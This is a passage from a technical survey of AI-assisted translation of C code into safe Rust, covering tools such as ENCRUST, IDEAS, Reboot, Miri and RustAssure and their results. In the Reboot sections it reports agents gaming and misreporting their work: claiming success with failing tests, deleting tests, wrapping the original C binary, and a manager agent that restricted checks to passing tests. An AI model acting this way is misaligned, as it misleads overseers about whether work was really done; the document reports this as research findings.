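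ENCRUST, which also starts from C2Rust's output, splits every function into a safe inner function that does the computation and a wrapper that keeps the old name, converts raw pointers and calls the inner function, much like version (c) of the array sum in the first section. Functions that the model hasn't reached yet keep calling the wrapper. Once the model has tried every function, a program that doesn't use AI removes wrappers by moving their pointer conversions into their callers. In the paper's example, the function `gettext_quote` ends up with a safe signature, but each of its callers gains an unsafe block containing `CStr::from_ptr`, so the safety contract now has to hold in several places.

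An agent with access to the whole program then works on problems that can't be fixed within a single function, such as global variables. The tool accepts a change only if the program compiles and every test that passed before still passes. The agent completed 790 of its 1,133 tasks, and across 15 programs the full system cut unsafe lines by 38%.

*ENCRUST* reports a clear lead over C2SaferRust and states that both systems used GPT-4o. But its coreutils counts for C2SaferRust all match those Nitin and colleagues published for GPT-4o mini, so part of the lead may come from ENCRUST's larger model.

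### Starting again from the C

Schesch and Ernst's system at Amazon translates C to Rust without C2Rust. An agent reads the C source in a directory that contains no tests, hands parts of larger programs to subagents, and continues until the Rust compiles. A second pass builds the original C as a library and writes tests that call the C and Rust versions with the same inputs. On 95 CRUST-Bench projects, 80 translations passed the benchmark's tests when the agent had only its own tests, and 86 passed when it could use the benchmark's. The previous best result on the benchmark's leaderboard was 70 out of 100.

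The table gives the main results. "Before" means C2Rust's output for the same programs.

| System and model | Programs | Tests passed | Unsafe lines, before → after | Raw pointer dereferences, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2SaferRust, GPT-4o mini | 7 coreutils programs, 65,117 lines | all | 50,668 → 38,947 | 3,471 → 2,716 |
| ENCRUST, GPT-4o | the same 7 | all | 50,668 → 25,724 | 3,471 → 1,489 |
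| ENCRUST, GPT-4o | 8 other C programs, 132,589 lines | all | 87,501 → 60,190 | 14,177 → 4,729 |
| SACTOR, GPT-4o | 100 short CodeNet programs | 79 programs | none left in those 79 | none left in those 79 |
| Amazon's agent, model not named | 21 programs averaging 984 lines | 95% of tests | 1,550 → 0 | not given |
| Amazon's agent, model not named | 95 CRUST-Bench projects | 86 projects | about 2,000 left (2%) | not given |
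| Amazon's agent, model not named | 44 DARPA test cases that need a C interface | 42 cases | 35,000 → 17,000 | not given |

Only the first two rows cover the same programs, but the results show a trade-off between removing unsafe code and producing programs that work. C2SaferRust and ENCRUST fall back on the unsafe code whenever a rewrite fails, so they pass every test but keep tens of thousands of unsafe lines. Systems that aim for safe Rust from the start leave little or no unsafe code, but some of their translated programs don't work. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the same trade-off in *C2RustXW*. Their translator cut unsafe code to 5.75%, but its translations of whole projects averaged 79% on semantic correctness. Amazon's agent comes closest to producing safe code that works, but only where no C program has to call the translated code, and Schesch and Ernst had not tried it on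 codebases above 10,000 lines.

### How far compiler errors take a model

All these systems need models that can repair their own errors. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 2,653 short C programs from programming contests. Six models translated each program, for a total of 15,918 translations. On the first attempt, 54% of GPT-4o's translations passed all their tests, compared with 10% for Llama 3, the weakest of the six.

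When a translation didn't compile, the researchers returned the compiler's errors to the model up to five times. Many of the most common errors remained, so they wrote instructions with worked examples for the eight most frequent kinds of error. GPT-4o eventually repaired 93.5% of its failed compilations, DeepSeek-V3 89.8%, and the four smaller models between 56% and 86%. On average across the six models, the worked examples resolved 74% of borrow-checker errors.

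Of the GPT-4o programs that compiled after repair, however, only 43% passed their tests. The researchers conclude that models often get the code to compile but lose the program's intended behaviour. Further repair rounds using the failed tests raised GPT-4o's overall success rate to 80%. For small, self-contained programs, even models from 2024 can usually get past the borrow checker, but getting the behaviour right is harder.

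The same study looked at whether bugs in the C code survived translation. An automatic checker found 10,375 potential faults in the C programs, most of them buffer overflows, accesses outside an array or arithmetic overflows. Three tools that look for memory bugs in Rust found none in the translations. The researchers then examined arithmetic overflows and null pointers by hand and found that the arithmetic overflows had often survived, because an ordinary release build of Rust doesn't check for them.

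They also found a memory bug in GPT-4o's translation of a C program for B+ trees, a kind of sorted index. The C program shifts entries in a loop that counts down from the number of keys to the insertion point. GPT-4o wrote this loop as a Rust range running from the larger number to the smaller, which Rust treats as empty. The translated program therefore never shifts the entries, a pointer stays null, and unsafe code later dereferences it and crashes. In safe Rust, the same loop-bounds mistake would have caused a wrong answer or a panic.

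### Training models on compiler and test results

A model can also learn from these signals during training. In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a larger model search for good sequences of translation steps, with a list of Rust rules as guidance and tests to judge the results. They trained small models to imitate the successful sequences, then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. A translation scored −1 if it didn't compile or passed no tests, and otherwise the fraction of tests it passed. A second score, with equal weight, came from a model that rated the reasoning.

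A model with 7 billion parameters at first translated 39% of 515 test programs correctly. Imitation training raised this to 68%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71%, after which none of the model's translations contained unsafe code. The newer GPT-5.4 mini translated 96% correctly without this training, but about 6% of its translations contained unsafe code.

Results were much worse on real systems code. On 107 functions from the Linux kernel, 38% of the trained model's translations compiled and 24% contained unsafe code. On 100 functions from Huawei's products, reinforcement learning raised the share with unsafe code from 10% to 19%, although it lowered the share for a smaller model. The test-based score does not penalize unsafe code, so a translation that uses a raw pointer can still get the maximum score. Neither set of functions came with tests, so nobody knows how many of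 the compiled translations were correct.

### Constructs that resist removal

Global variables account for most of the unsafe code in SafeTrans's translations. Any part of a C program can use a global variable, so replacing one safely requires editing every use in every file. ENCRUST's agent turns a variable that never changes into a constant, uses an atomic type for a single number and puts a lock around anything larger. It replaced 227 of 363 variables this way. Locks don't work for variables that a signal handler uses, because the handler can interrupt code that holds the lock and then wait forever for it.

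A C program may use an unrelated variable to record which kind of value a union holds, or may not record it at all. The safe Rust equivalent stores a tag with the value, so a translator must first work out what serves as the tag in the C code. When Nitin and colleagues tried Crown, the rule-based analysis from which SACTOR takes its pointer hints, it handled only four of ten benchmark programs because of unions and functions that take a variable number of arguments.

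A void pointer, `void *` in C, is an address with no type. Safe Rust requires the type, which may be visible only in the callers. C pointers to arrays also lack a length. ENCRUST instructs its model to assume a conservative fixed length when it cannot infer the length of an array inside a struct, and to mark the line with a comment. If that length is too large and no test reaches the end of the array, the program contains an out-of-bounds read that the compiler accepts.

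Function addresses cause a fault that is harder to notice. C code sometimes converts a function to a bare address and calls it later. If a translator gives that function safe parameter types, the conversion still compiles, but the later call passes its arguments in the old form, which is undefined behaviour. Tests reveal this only if they make that call. ENCRUST therefore searches the source for such conversions and leaves those functions to the agent, which may keep a small unsafe wrapper.

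Shared pointers are hard to convert to safe Rust, as theory predicts, because C lets several parts of a program hold and change the same object. Overlapping borrows were among the errors that stopped SACTOR's second stage. In lil, a small interpreter with many callbacks and pointers to pointers, ENCRUST reduced the number of raw pointer declarations only from 416 to 382.

Sharing can also create new bugs while a translation is half finished. If a translated function converts a C struct into a Rust one and takes ownership of the text it points to, Rust frees that text when the function ends, even though untranslated code may still be using it. ENCRUST's instructions to the model require it to copy the data instead. According to the paper, only tests check this rule, and violations in untested code go undetected.

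Unsafe code is hardest to remove at the boundary with C. ENCRUST halved the unsafe lines in the coreutils programs but removed only 10% of the unsafe calls. Nitin and colleagues observed that models tend to wrap a call to a C library function in an unsafe block when they could replace it with a Rust function. Better models or prompts should fix this, but they won't remove the unsafe code in an interface that outside C programs need.

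### What a lower count measures

Counts of unsafe code are easy to misread. Nitin and colleagues point out that deleting line breaks would lower the number of unsafe lines. Percentages depend on the length of the whole program. On one set of 38 DARPA test cases, 37% of the lines from Amazon's agent were unsafe, compared with 28% for C2Rust, but the agent's code had about 1,000 unsafe lines and C2Rust's had about 3,000. In ENCRUST's coreutils comparison, the code from EvoC2Rust, another AI translator, had the fewest raw pointers but did not compile. SACTOR's result of no unsafe code covers only the translations that succeeded.

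Even an exact count of unsafe lines doesn't show whether a program has memory bugs, because 20,000 unsafe lines can all meet their contracts, while a single wrong array length is enough to cause a bug. Reducing the count still helps, because the compiler checks the rest of the code and reviewers have fewer contracts to examine. But the unsafe lines that remain tend to be the hard ones, where the C didn't make the length, type or owner of the data clear. Halving the count therefore probably removes less than half of the risk.

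Passing all the tests, as reported in the table, gives only limited assurance. ENCRUST's tests ran 945 of the 2,366 functions in its 15 programs. For eight of the programs, the researchers generated inputs by fuzzing and discarded any that crashed the C program or made its output vary between runs, because they needed stable outputs to compare against. Crashes and varying output are also typical symptoms of a memory bug, so the tests were likely to miss the inputs on which the safety of the Rust matters most.

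### Instructions to keep the bugs

Schesch and Ernst instruct their agent to reproduce bugs in the C program exactly rather than fix them, and in the second pass they treat the C as always right. This makes sense because other software may depend on odd behaviour, and an agent allowed to fix bugs could explain away its own mistakes as corrections. Comparing two programs also requires treating one of them as the reference.

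The instruction is clear for a logic bug, such as rounding the wrong way, and safe Rust can reproduce the bug. It is unclear for a memory bug, because C doesn't define what happens. In Wallach's password check, the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte, but the program may still appear to work. A Rust version with a growable string can match that behavior without the overflow. A much longer input lets an attacker in, and a translation that copied this effect too would have to keep the overflow, through raw pointers or by simulating C's memory. The same prompt asks for safe Rust wherever possible, so the two instructions conflict, and Schesch and Ernst don't report how the agent resolved such cases.

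A translation meant to improve security needs a narrower rule. It should match the C on every input for which C defines the result, and stop safely or return an error on all others. A translation that follows this rule would still keep any security flaw that isn't a memory bug, such as a missing permission check, and someone would have to fix that flaw separately.

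## Experiments that forbid unsafe code

If an AI translator may not write unsafe code, its translation must follow safe Rust's memory rules to compile, and it has no safety contracts of its own. Provided that the compiler and the underlying libraries are sound, the compiler has checked the translation's memory safety for every input, and nobody needs to read it for memory bugs. This is the best argument against the claim that people must check AI translations by hand.

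Models seldom use unsafe code on short programs, even when allowed to. *AdaTrans* reports three runs, each of which left exactly one program with an unsafe block, about 1.2% of the translations that passed validation. The recurring case was a C program that kept lookup tables in global variables. The model copied them as mutable globals, although Rust's standard library has safe types for this purpose. Without the paper's repair system, the same model had a similar rate, 1.05%.

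### The setting and its limits

One line at the top of a program's source code turns this preference into a rule:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

The compiler then refuses to build the program if it finds an unsafe block. According to Rust's *Static UNSAFE_CODE* page, the check also catches `no_mangle`, the attribute that fixes the name C code uses to find a Rust function, so wrapper (c) of the array sum would not compile under this line. A weaker setting, `deny`, also stops the build, but a later line can switch it off for part of the code. According to Rust's *Attribute forbid* page, nothing in the source can relax `forbid` in this way. To get unsafe code to compile, a model would have to delete the line, which a translation tool can easily prevent.

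The line applies only to the code that contains it. According to Rust's *Lint Levels* chapter, Cargo, the standard build tool, silences such checks when it compiles the libraries a program depends on. A program can therefore forbid unsafe code and still call a library that contains a lot of it, as ordinary Rust programs do when they use the standard library.

The other condition is a correct compiler, and a ban on unsafe code does not prevent compiler bugs like the one behind cve-rs. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* plan explains that such bugs stay open because simple fixes would also break valid safe programs. *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) announced that Rust's developers had switched on a rewritten part of the type checker in the compiler's test version after nearly four years of work. They expect it to let them fix the remaining known holes in the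 type system.

### Intel's retry loop

IDEAS, the Intel translator that keeps unsafe code out of the translated core, puts the `forbid` line at the top of every module. It translates one function, type or global variable at a time, starting with those that others depend on. Ordinary software, without AI, assembles the model's input from the C code, examples of how the rest of the program uses it, and the Rust written so far, with distant functions cut down to their signatures. IDEAS then compiles the model's output. If the build fails, because of an unsafe block or for any other reason, IDEAS tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

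Arvinte and Cornelius ran this loop on the command-line example program of libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git. The program and library together had about 112,000 lines of C. Claude Opus 4.6 translated them into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks. It worked in about 4,600 pieces at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total, and no piece failed more than four times in a row. Brockman's claim that Rust code that compiles is approximately correct should hold best in a case like this.

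The program compiled but didn't work. `git help` ran, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, immediately stopped with a panic, Rust's controlled crash. One cause was that the code compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. Rust treats this comparison as safe, but in this program it was always false. The model had also left several file-handling functions as stubs, which have the right signature but don't do the work. Arvinte and Cornelius had deliberately withheld the tests, so the only feedback came from the compiler, which accepts stubs as well as finished functions.

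A developer working with an AI coding assistant made the repairs in eight hours, spending about $6.50 on model use. `git blame` then gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository, and the project's benchmark script ran without crashing. Those checks cover a small part of the 116,000 lines, so other stubs may remain.

Test feedback during translation helps a little more. On 80 small C projects from DARPA's programme, which use features such as untyped pointers and manual memory management, GPT-5.4 translated 63 fully correctly without test feedback and 70 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 73 to 75.

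### Reboot: one feature at a time

Interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, are worth translating because they often run scripts from strangers. They are also hard to translate because their parts share a great deal of data. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Reboot, a system that translated six interpreters into Rust with no unsafe blocks or raw pointers.

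Reboot splits a program by feature, while most translators split it by function, because a feature like exception handling in an interpreter runs through many functions and files. Starting from the full C program, it removes one or a few features at a time, together with their tests. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, this gave 17 versions. The smallest can only print a piece of text, the next handles arithmetic, and regular expressions appear near the end. Reboot translates the smallest version into Rust and then adds the features back in order, so each step ends with a complete program that it can run and test.

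Within a step, agents may reorganise the code as they like. For example, the C code for regular expressions handles an error by jumping out of several nested functions, so it must keep a record of memory to free afterwards. In the Rust version, each function returns the error to its caller, and Rust frees the memory through ownership. A translator that had to preserve each function's signature could not easily make that change.

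Every agent is a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own instructions. One translates the code, another runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers, and a third reviews the code and rejects any unsafe block. A manager agent reads their reports and decides what happens next, while a conventional program stops it from skipping stages. When Reboot restored regular expressions to mujs, the first attempt passed 122 of 168 tests, and later attempts eventually passed all 168. The reviewer then sent the code back because of 11 compiler warnings, and the step finished without human help.

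All six translations passed every test that Reboot had during the work. The researchers also wrote separate tests that Reboot never saw.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Lines of Rust | Hours | Cost | Human interventions | Unseen tests passed | Median run time (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk (text processing) | 6,332 | 9,514 | 36 | $714 | 1 | 79% | 1.51 |
| gnu-bc (calculator) | 7,525 | 6,784 | 28 | $463 | 1 | 79% | 1.32 |
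| wren (Wren) | 8,325 | 12,191 | 46 | $950 | 8 | 92% | 1.28 |
| picoc (subset of C) | 8,486 | 14,259 | 46 | $971 | 4 | 70% | 1.34 |
| mujs (JavaScript) | 17,090 | 16,235 | 45 | $958 | 4 | 75% | 1.39 |
| pocketpy (subset of Python) | 23,271 | 24,348 | 90 | $1,782 | 11 | 62% | 0.80 |

Each row describes a single run, because repeating them would have cost too much, and another run could give different figures.

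### What the human interventions were about

Reboot's agents asked for help 125 times. Another agent, standing in for the user, handled 96 of these requests, and one of the researchers answered the other 29 in about five minutes each. The researcher wrote instructions but no code. Ten of the researcher's answers clarified the task, seven clarified the working procedure, six corrected an agent that had gone off course, three settled a design question, and three dealt with technical failures such as timeouts.

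The researcher often had to refuse to let an agent stop early. In the awk translation, the translating agent reported success with 57 of 191 tests failing. In pocketpy, an agent proposed accepting 35 passing tests out of 44 because it judged that the rest required redesigning the parser. The agent testing mujs removed 21 tests that it had wrongly judged to need features not yet implemented.

Two of the design decisions were about unsafe code in picoc. The reviewing agent found 83 unsafe blocks, and the translating agent argued that calls to the operating system made them unavoidable. The researcher told it to use existing packages that offer safe interfaces to those calls. The researcher also rejected the four unsafe blocks that then remained inside safe wrappers. Scripts that call `fork` or `ftruncate`, two of the functions involved, now get an error message. So the Rust picoc does less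 than the C version, and some of its unsafe code has moved into third-party packages that still have to be trusted.

### Twenty old vulnerabilities put back

The CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities has 30 entries for mujs. Wang and colleagues put 20 of these faults back into the latest C code and translated the result with Reboot. They ran the published attack inputs on both versions and compared the C and Rust code for each fault by hand. "Mitigated" in the table means the memory corruption is gone but the program can fail in another way.

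| Fault in the C | Number | Eliminated | Mitigated | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow or out-of-bounds read | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Use-after-free | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Integer overflow leading to memory corruption | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Null pointer dereference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the generated bytecode | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack exhaustion | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No memory corruption remained in the first four rows, as the compiler's guarantee predicts for any program in safe Rust. Most of the attack inputs now run normally or end in an error message, but three of the nine in the first row still crash the program, two by exhausting the stack and one by asking for more memory than the machine has.

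Ownership accounts for only two of the 18 eliminated or mitigated faults. In one, a script could make the C interpreter free an object's property while another function still held a pointer to it. The Rust function returns a copy of the property, so deleting the original is harmless.

Bounds checks helped in four cases and stricter types in five. The C code for reading a script ran past the end of the text in two places. In Rust, the function that fetches the next character returns an `Option`, which holds either a character or nothing, and the caller must handle both cases. Another fault came from converting "not a number" to an integer, which is undefined behaviour in C, and using the result as an array index. Rust defines the conversion's result as zero.

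Three faults disappeared because the model used Rust's standard library. The C code wrote a formatted number of up to 40 bytes into a 32-byte buffer, whereas Rust's `format!` allocates a string of the right size. The other two faults came from a hand-written number parser, which the model replaced with Rust's own.

The largest group, six faults, disappeared or became milder because the program's design changed. The C interpreter finds unused memory with a hand-written garbage collector, which had a use-after-free bug. The Rust version replaces the collector with `Rc<RefCell<T>>`, the reference-counted type from *&INATOR*'s argument. As a result, a long-running script can leak memory through circular references.

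Both remaining faults involve the stack, the limited region of memory that holds data for function calls in progress. In mujs, the function that computes the size of a regular expression calls itself once for each level of nesting, with no limit, so a deeply nested expression uses up the stack. The Rust translation still crashes because its function does the same, and Rust's memory rules don't limit how deeply a function may call itself. In the other case, the parser has no depth limit. The attack input doesn't crash an ordinary build, but Wang and colleagues count the fault as remaining because the recursion is still unlimited.

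Wang and colleagues caution that the model may have seen the public fixes for these faults in its training data and applied them. The third stack fault may be an example, because the Rust code stops matching a regular expression after 1,024 levels, a limit that the C code being translated lacked. This matters mostly for faults that safe Rust permits, such as stack exhaustion and the bytecode errors, and for whether an attack ends in a clean error or a crash. Even without knowing the fixes, the model could not have produced a buffer overflow in safe Rust, provided the compiler and libraries were sound.

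### The costs of the ban

The main drawback is that the Rust versions passed 100% of the provided tests but only 62% to 92% of unseen ones. The provided tests ran between 74% and 88% of the lines of C, so they were not especially thin. On an official JavaScript test suite, the Rust version of mujs passed 8,268 (84%) of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes. The other 16% would matter to a website that relied on mujs, even though none of those failures should be a memory bug.

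The slowdown is a smaller drawback. The median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long in Rust for five of the programs and less time for pocketpy, while the total time was 1.16 to 2.62 times that of the C. Reboot did not optimise for speed. The measurements may be imprecise because a typical test lasts only one to three milliseconds, including program startup. In the paper's appendix, the columns for Rust running times and for ratios hold the same figures, so one is probably mislabelled.

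Some programs cannot be translated entirely into safe Rust. A just-in-time compiler, which fast JavaScript engines use, writes machine code into memory and then runs it, and the Rust compiler cannot check that code. Arvinte and Cornelius put firmware that uses assembly or calls low-level hardware libraries in the same category. Reboot also requires self-contained programs without complicated outside libraries, though it handled two ordinary command-line tools as well as the interpreters.

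Wang and colleagues considered letting agents write some unsafe code but decided against it because they expected subtle memory bugs that would be difficult to find automatically. Their work is the strongest evidence that a translation can leave nothing for people to check for memory safety, yet they agree with others that somebody must check unsafe code.

### The translation that ran the original

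The researchers also ran Reboot's agents on each whole program at once to measure the effect of splitting by feature. The results on provided tests were nearly as good for five of the six programs, but picoc's score on unseen tests fell from 70% to 49%, and mujs's score on the official JavaScript suite fell from 84% to 36%.

On pocketpy, the largest program, this version failed twice. In the first attempt, the translating agent wrote a program that only called the original C binary. The system caught this, and the manager agent later gave up on the task as too complex. The researchers then removed its option to give up. In the second attempt, the manager told the testing and reviewing agents to look only at tests that already passed. A new manager, brought in to repeat the whole check, did the same.

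Starting another program is an ordinary safe operation in Rust. A translation that runs the original C binary can therefore compile under the `forbid` line and pass every test while keeping every memory bug of the original. A person or tool must also check that the Rust code does the work itself. This takes far less effort than reviewing unsafe code. Searching for code that launches other programs or links to C libraries would find most such cases, as would running the tests on a machine without the C binary. The second attempt is more worrying because the agents meant to catch cheating followed a manager that was cheating.

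### People doing the same task

In April 2024, students on a computer security course translated C to safe Rust by hand. *Translating C To Rust: Lessons from a User Study* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the work of the 33 who agreed to take part. They knew C but were new to Rust, and each had 20 days to translate one of eight C programs of 322 to 536 lines. Students were not allowed to use the `unsafe` keyword and were asked to match the behaviour of the C, with tests covering at least 85% of its lines. They could use any tools, including language models.

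In the study by Li and colleagues, students produced 31 translations that compiled, all in safe Rust. Two of the C programs had three known memory bugs in total, and every translation of those programs removed them. In one of these bugs, a library stored a pointer to the caller's text and kept using it after the caller had freed the text. The borrow checker doesn't allow that, so all the students who translated the library copied the text instead. The translations were hardly slower overall. When Li and colleagues compared the closest Rust version of each program with the C original, five of the eight Rust versions ran faster.

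Students also avoided much of what makes AI translations unsafe. Nineteen replaced global variables with local data passed between functions. When two C pointers referred to the same text, the students usually rewrote the code to need only one pointer or copied the text.

Li and colleagues fuzzed each C program for an hour to generate inputs, then ran up to 300 of them on both the C and Rust versions. None of the 31 translations matched the C on every input, and 27 differed on more than half. Many failures came from Rust's string type, which accepts only valid Unicode text, while C accepts any bytes. Some differences are desirable, such as a panic where the C would read past the end of an array. Others were mistakes, as in one student's text-centring program, which put the wrong number of spaces before a line whenever the spare width was odd. The student had tested only even widths.

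Fuzzing tends to produce unusual inputs, so these rates are not comparable with Reboot's 62% to 92%. In both experiments, however, the translations complied with the ban on unsafe code, and the tests that the translators used missed many differences in behaviour.

The automatic tools of the time did much worse on the same eight programs. Laertes produced code that compiled for seven of them, but 94% of its references were still raw pointers. Crown's code compiled for only two. Both tools removed only one of the three known memory bugs, a read past the end of a global array, which Rust checks for even in otherwise unsafe code. Flourine and Vert, which used GPT-4, wrote mostly safe code, but it did not compile for any of the eight. Two years later, Reboot translated programs about 15 to 60 times as long.

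Experienced programmers leave similar gaps. Li and colleagues found a single line of unsafe code in six programs from uutils, a mature Rust rewrite of the basic Unix commands. One of the six, `test`, passes the entire test suite of the C original, but it behaved differently from the original on about half of 300 fuzzed inputs. At least 23.6% of the inputs exposed real differences in logic, mostly in error messages.

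## Tests of translated code: Miri, fuzzing and Google's giflib rewrite

Most translators leave some unsafe code, and the quickest way to look for broken safety contracts is to run it. Ordinary tests are poor at finding them, because a program that reads freed memory often still produces the right output. Miri, the interpreter that Microsoft's guidelines require for unsafe code, checks each memory access.

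### How Miri works

C programs often keep the address of an element in an array that later grows. A line-by-line translation of such code could contain the fault in this test:

```rust
#[test]
fn first_key_survives_a_push() {
    let mut keys = vec![10, 20];
    let first = keys.as_ptr();           // raw pointer to the first key
    keys.push(30);                       // the array has to grow
    assert_eq!(unsafe { *first }, 10);   // may read freed memory
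}
```

If `first` were an ordinary reference, the borrow checker would reject the push. Because it is a raw pointer, the code compiles, and the test passes on a typical Linux machine. The array has room for two numbers, so the push needs more memory, but the system's memory allocator rounds small requests up and can usually extend the array in place. With more keys or a different allocator, the array moves, and `first` then points to freed memory.

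Under Miri the test fails every time. Miri executes a simplified form of the program, called MIR, one step at a time instead of compiling the program to machine code. It treats memory as a set of separate allocations, each with its own number, and records whether each byte is initialised (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026, *Miri*). Each pointer carries an address and its provenance, which is the number of the allocation it came from. In the test, `first` carries the number of the original two-key array. The push creates a new allocation, copies the keys and frees the old one. When the last line reads through `first`, Miri detects that its allocation no longer exists and stops with a message showing where the memory was allocated and freed. Miri would reject the read even if the new array had the same address, because `first` still carries the old allocation's number.

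Provenance also matters in compiled programs. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a program takes a pointer to a variable `y`, adds the distance from `y` to another variable `x`, and writes 2 through the result. The resulting pointer has the address of `x`, but in the optimised build `x` doesn't appear to change, because the compiler assumed that a pointer derived from `y` could not modify `x`.

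Miri also checks that values are valid for their type, that addresses are aligned, and that threads don't access the same data without synchronising. It can check code that mixes references and raw pointers against either of two proposed versions of the borrowing rules, Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows. The compiler accepts the wrapper in the first section that makes both a shared and a mutable reference from the same address, but Miri's borrowing check reports it if a test passes that address twice.

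Expert programmers have made mistakes of this kind. Rust's standard package for random numbers read from misaligned addresses on Intel-type processors. Its developers noted in a comment, correctly, that those processors allow this, but Rust forbids it. Developers of the TiKV database used ordinary pointer arithmetic to move a pointer outside its allocation, which Rust forbids even if the pointer isn't used there. Miri found both mistakes, and a translator that follows C habits could easily make either one.

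### What a clean run leaves open

Jung and colleagues call Miri the first tool that can find all "de-facto" undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs. "De-facto" means whatever current versions of the compiler treat as undefined, because Rust has no finished definition. Jung (2025), in *What's "new" in Miri*, warns that a program that passes today might still have undefined behaviour under a future compiler. "Deterministic" excludes programs whose behaviour depends on chance, such as the order in which threads run. Miri tries one possible execution at a time, and an option repeats the run with different random choices. In one of the paper's examples, two threads use a variable without a lock, and Miri finds the fault in about 90% of executions. It finds the fault in about 25% of executions in a subtler example, which involves the order in which one thread's writes reach another.

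Foreign code is a bigger obstacle for translated programs. According to its documentation, Miri has its own versions of a few system functions, such as basic file access, but cannot use a network or run most C code. To measure how much this matters, Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the tests of the 100,778 Rust packages with the most recent downloads, of which 59,136 built and had tests. Miri ran the tests of 52% of these without a problem, found undefined behaviour in 7.8% and met an unsupported operation in 21.7%. The rest mostly ran out of time or failed for other reasons. Miri has also found undefined behaviour in Bun's Rust code, which the next section discusses.

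SACTOR and ENCRUST test each new Rust function while the rest of the program is still C. Miri cannot run such a half-translated program, except through experimental support for calling compiled C, which doesn't check what the C code does. Many safety contracts remain at the boundary between the two languages. In *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024), McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich joined Miri to an interpreter for compiled C code and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries. Many broke the borrowing rules, though Tree Borrows permitted considerably more of the code than Stacked Borrows did. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) presents CapsLock, which applies Rust's pointer rules to foreign code too. The researchers ran it on the tests of 10,478 packages for which Miri had reported unsupported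 operations, and found eight previously unknown violations.

Miri also cannot show that an interface is sound, because a test suite contains only some of the possible safe callers. *Yuga* (2023), a paper about a tool that finds wrong lifetime annotations, tested Miri on 27 planted bugs in which a function's signature let a reference be used for too long. Miri detected all 27 when the tests included a caller that misused the function, and none when they did not. The research tools SyRust and Crabtree have found new bugs by generating safe callers and running them in Miri, but they cannot generate every caller either.

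### Sanitizers

Miri is also slow. Jung and colleagues measured it at 3,000 to 7,000 times slower than an unoptimised compiled version on a small program that fills an array and adds one to each element. This is acceptable for a test suite but not for fuzzing, which needs very large numbers of runs.

Sanitizers are faster because the program still runs as machine code, with checks inserted by the compiler. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each allocation with a forbidden zone and delays the reuse of freed memory. Before each read or write, the program checks that the address isn't forbidden. AddressSanitizer would catch the fault in the `keys` test, because whenever an array grows, it moves the array and marks the old memory as freed. According to Jung and colleagues, the main sanitizers slow a program by less than a factor of ten. They also work on C, so a team can use the same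 checks on both the C and the Rust in a partly translated program.

AddressSanitizer is faster than Miri but less precise. It misses an access that jumps over the forbidden zone and lands inside another live allocation. By default it also misses an overflow from one field of a struct into the next. No sanitizer checks provenance or whether a value is valid for its type, and the compiler may optimise away a faulty operation before it inserts the checks. For a given input, a clean run under Miri is therefore better evidence than a clean run under AddressSanitizer. But a fuzzer can try hundreds of times as many inputs with AddressSanitizer in the same time, and AddressSanitizer detects buffer overflows and use-after-free, the faults that attackers use most.

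### Comparing the old program with the new

A fuzzer runs a program on generated inputs. Most fuzzers start from a few examples, change them at random, and keep any input that reaches new code to change further. Differential fuzzing runs the C and Rust versions on the same input and compares the results. This suits translation well because nobody has to specify the correct output for each input.

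As with the students' translations, not every mismatch is a mistake, so a person or another program has to sort them. Matching results don't rule out a memory bug, because a line-by-line translation can reproduce an overflow so that both programs overwrite the same data and print the same output. Building both programs with AddressSanitizer would reveal many such cases.

A fuzzer can only find bugs that its harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test, allows to happen. Runtime Verification, a software verification company, describes a rewrite of a Linux kernel parser that had a known buffer overflow. The C code counts the items in its input, allocates memory for that number, and then parses the items into it. The overflow happens when the parser writes more items than were counted. A simpler harness would have given the parser a large, ready-made buffer, and the overflow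 could never have happened, so the company kept the counting step in its copy of the C code.

### RustAssure's comparison of formulas

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compares C functions with their Rust translations without choosing particular inputs. The tool has a language model translate each function, sends back any compiler errors, and asks again if the result contains unsafe code. It then runs both versions by symbolic execution with the KLEE engine. Each argument starts as an unknown, such as *x*. When the code reaches a condition that depends on *x*, the engine follows both branches and records what must be true of *x* on each. A function's result is therefore a set of formulas. For example, a function that converts characters to lower case returns *x* + 40 for one range of *x*. The tool turns the C and Rust formulas into graphs and counts the changes needed to make one graph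 match the other. If the count is zero, the results are equivalent.

Bai and Palit translated five C programs and libraries with 176 functions in all, using four models that are now old.

| Model | Functions that compiled | Outputs equivalent to the C | Average share of unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 158 | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 146 | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 124 | 71% | 31% |
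| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 80% | 59% |

The third column counts return values and other outputs only for the functions that compiled. Claude's higher score therefore comes from fewer functions, which contain far more unsafe code.

Among the differences, the researchers found 12 distinct subtle bugs, which affected 20 translated functions. One was in GPT-4o's translation of a C function that sets a block size whenever it receives a valid pointer. The Rust version set the size only if the old size was not zero. Another bug was in a function that reads one character of UTF-8 text. When the text is invalid, the C function returns −1 and stores the text's first byte in a second output. The Rust version also returned −1 but stored a half-decoded value. The library's tests missed this because they checked only the −1 for invalid text.

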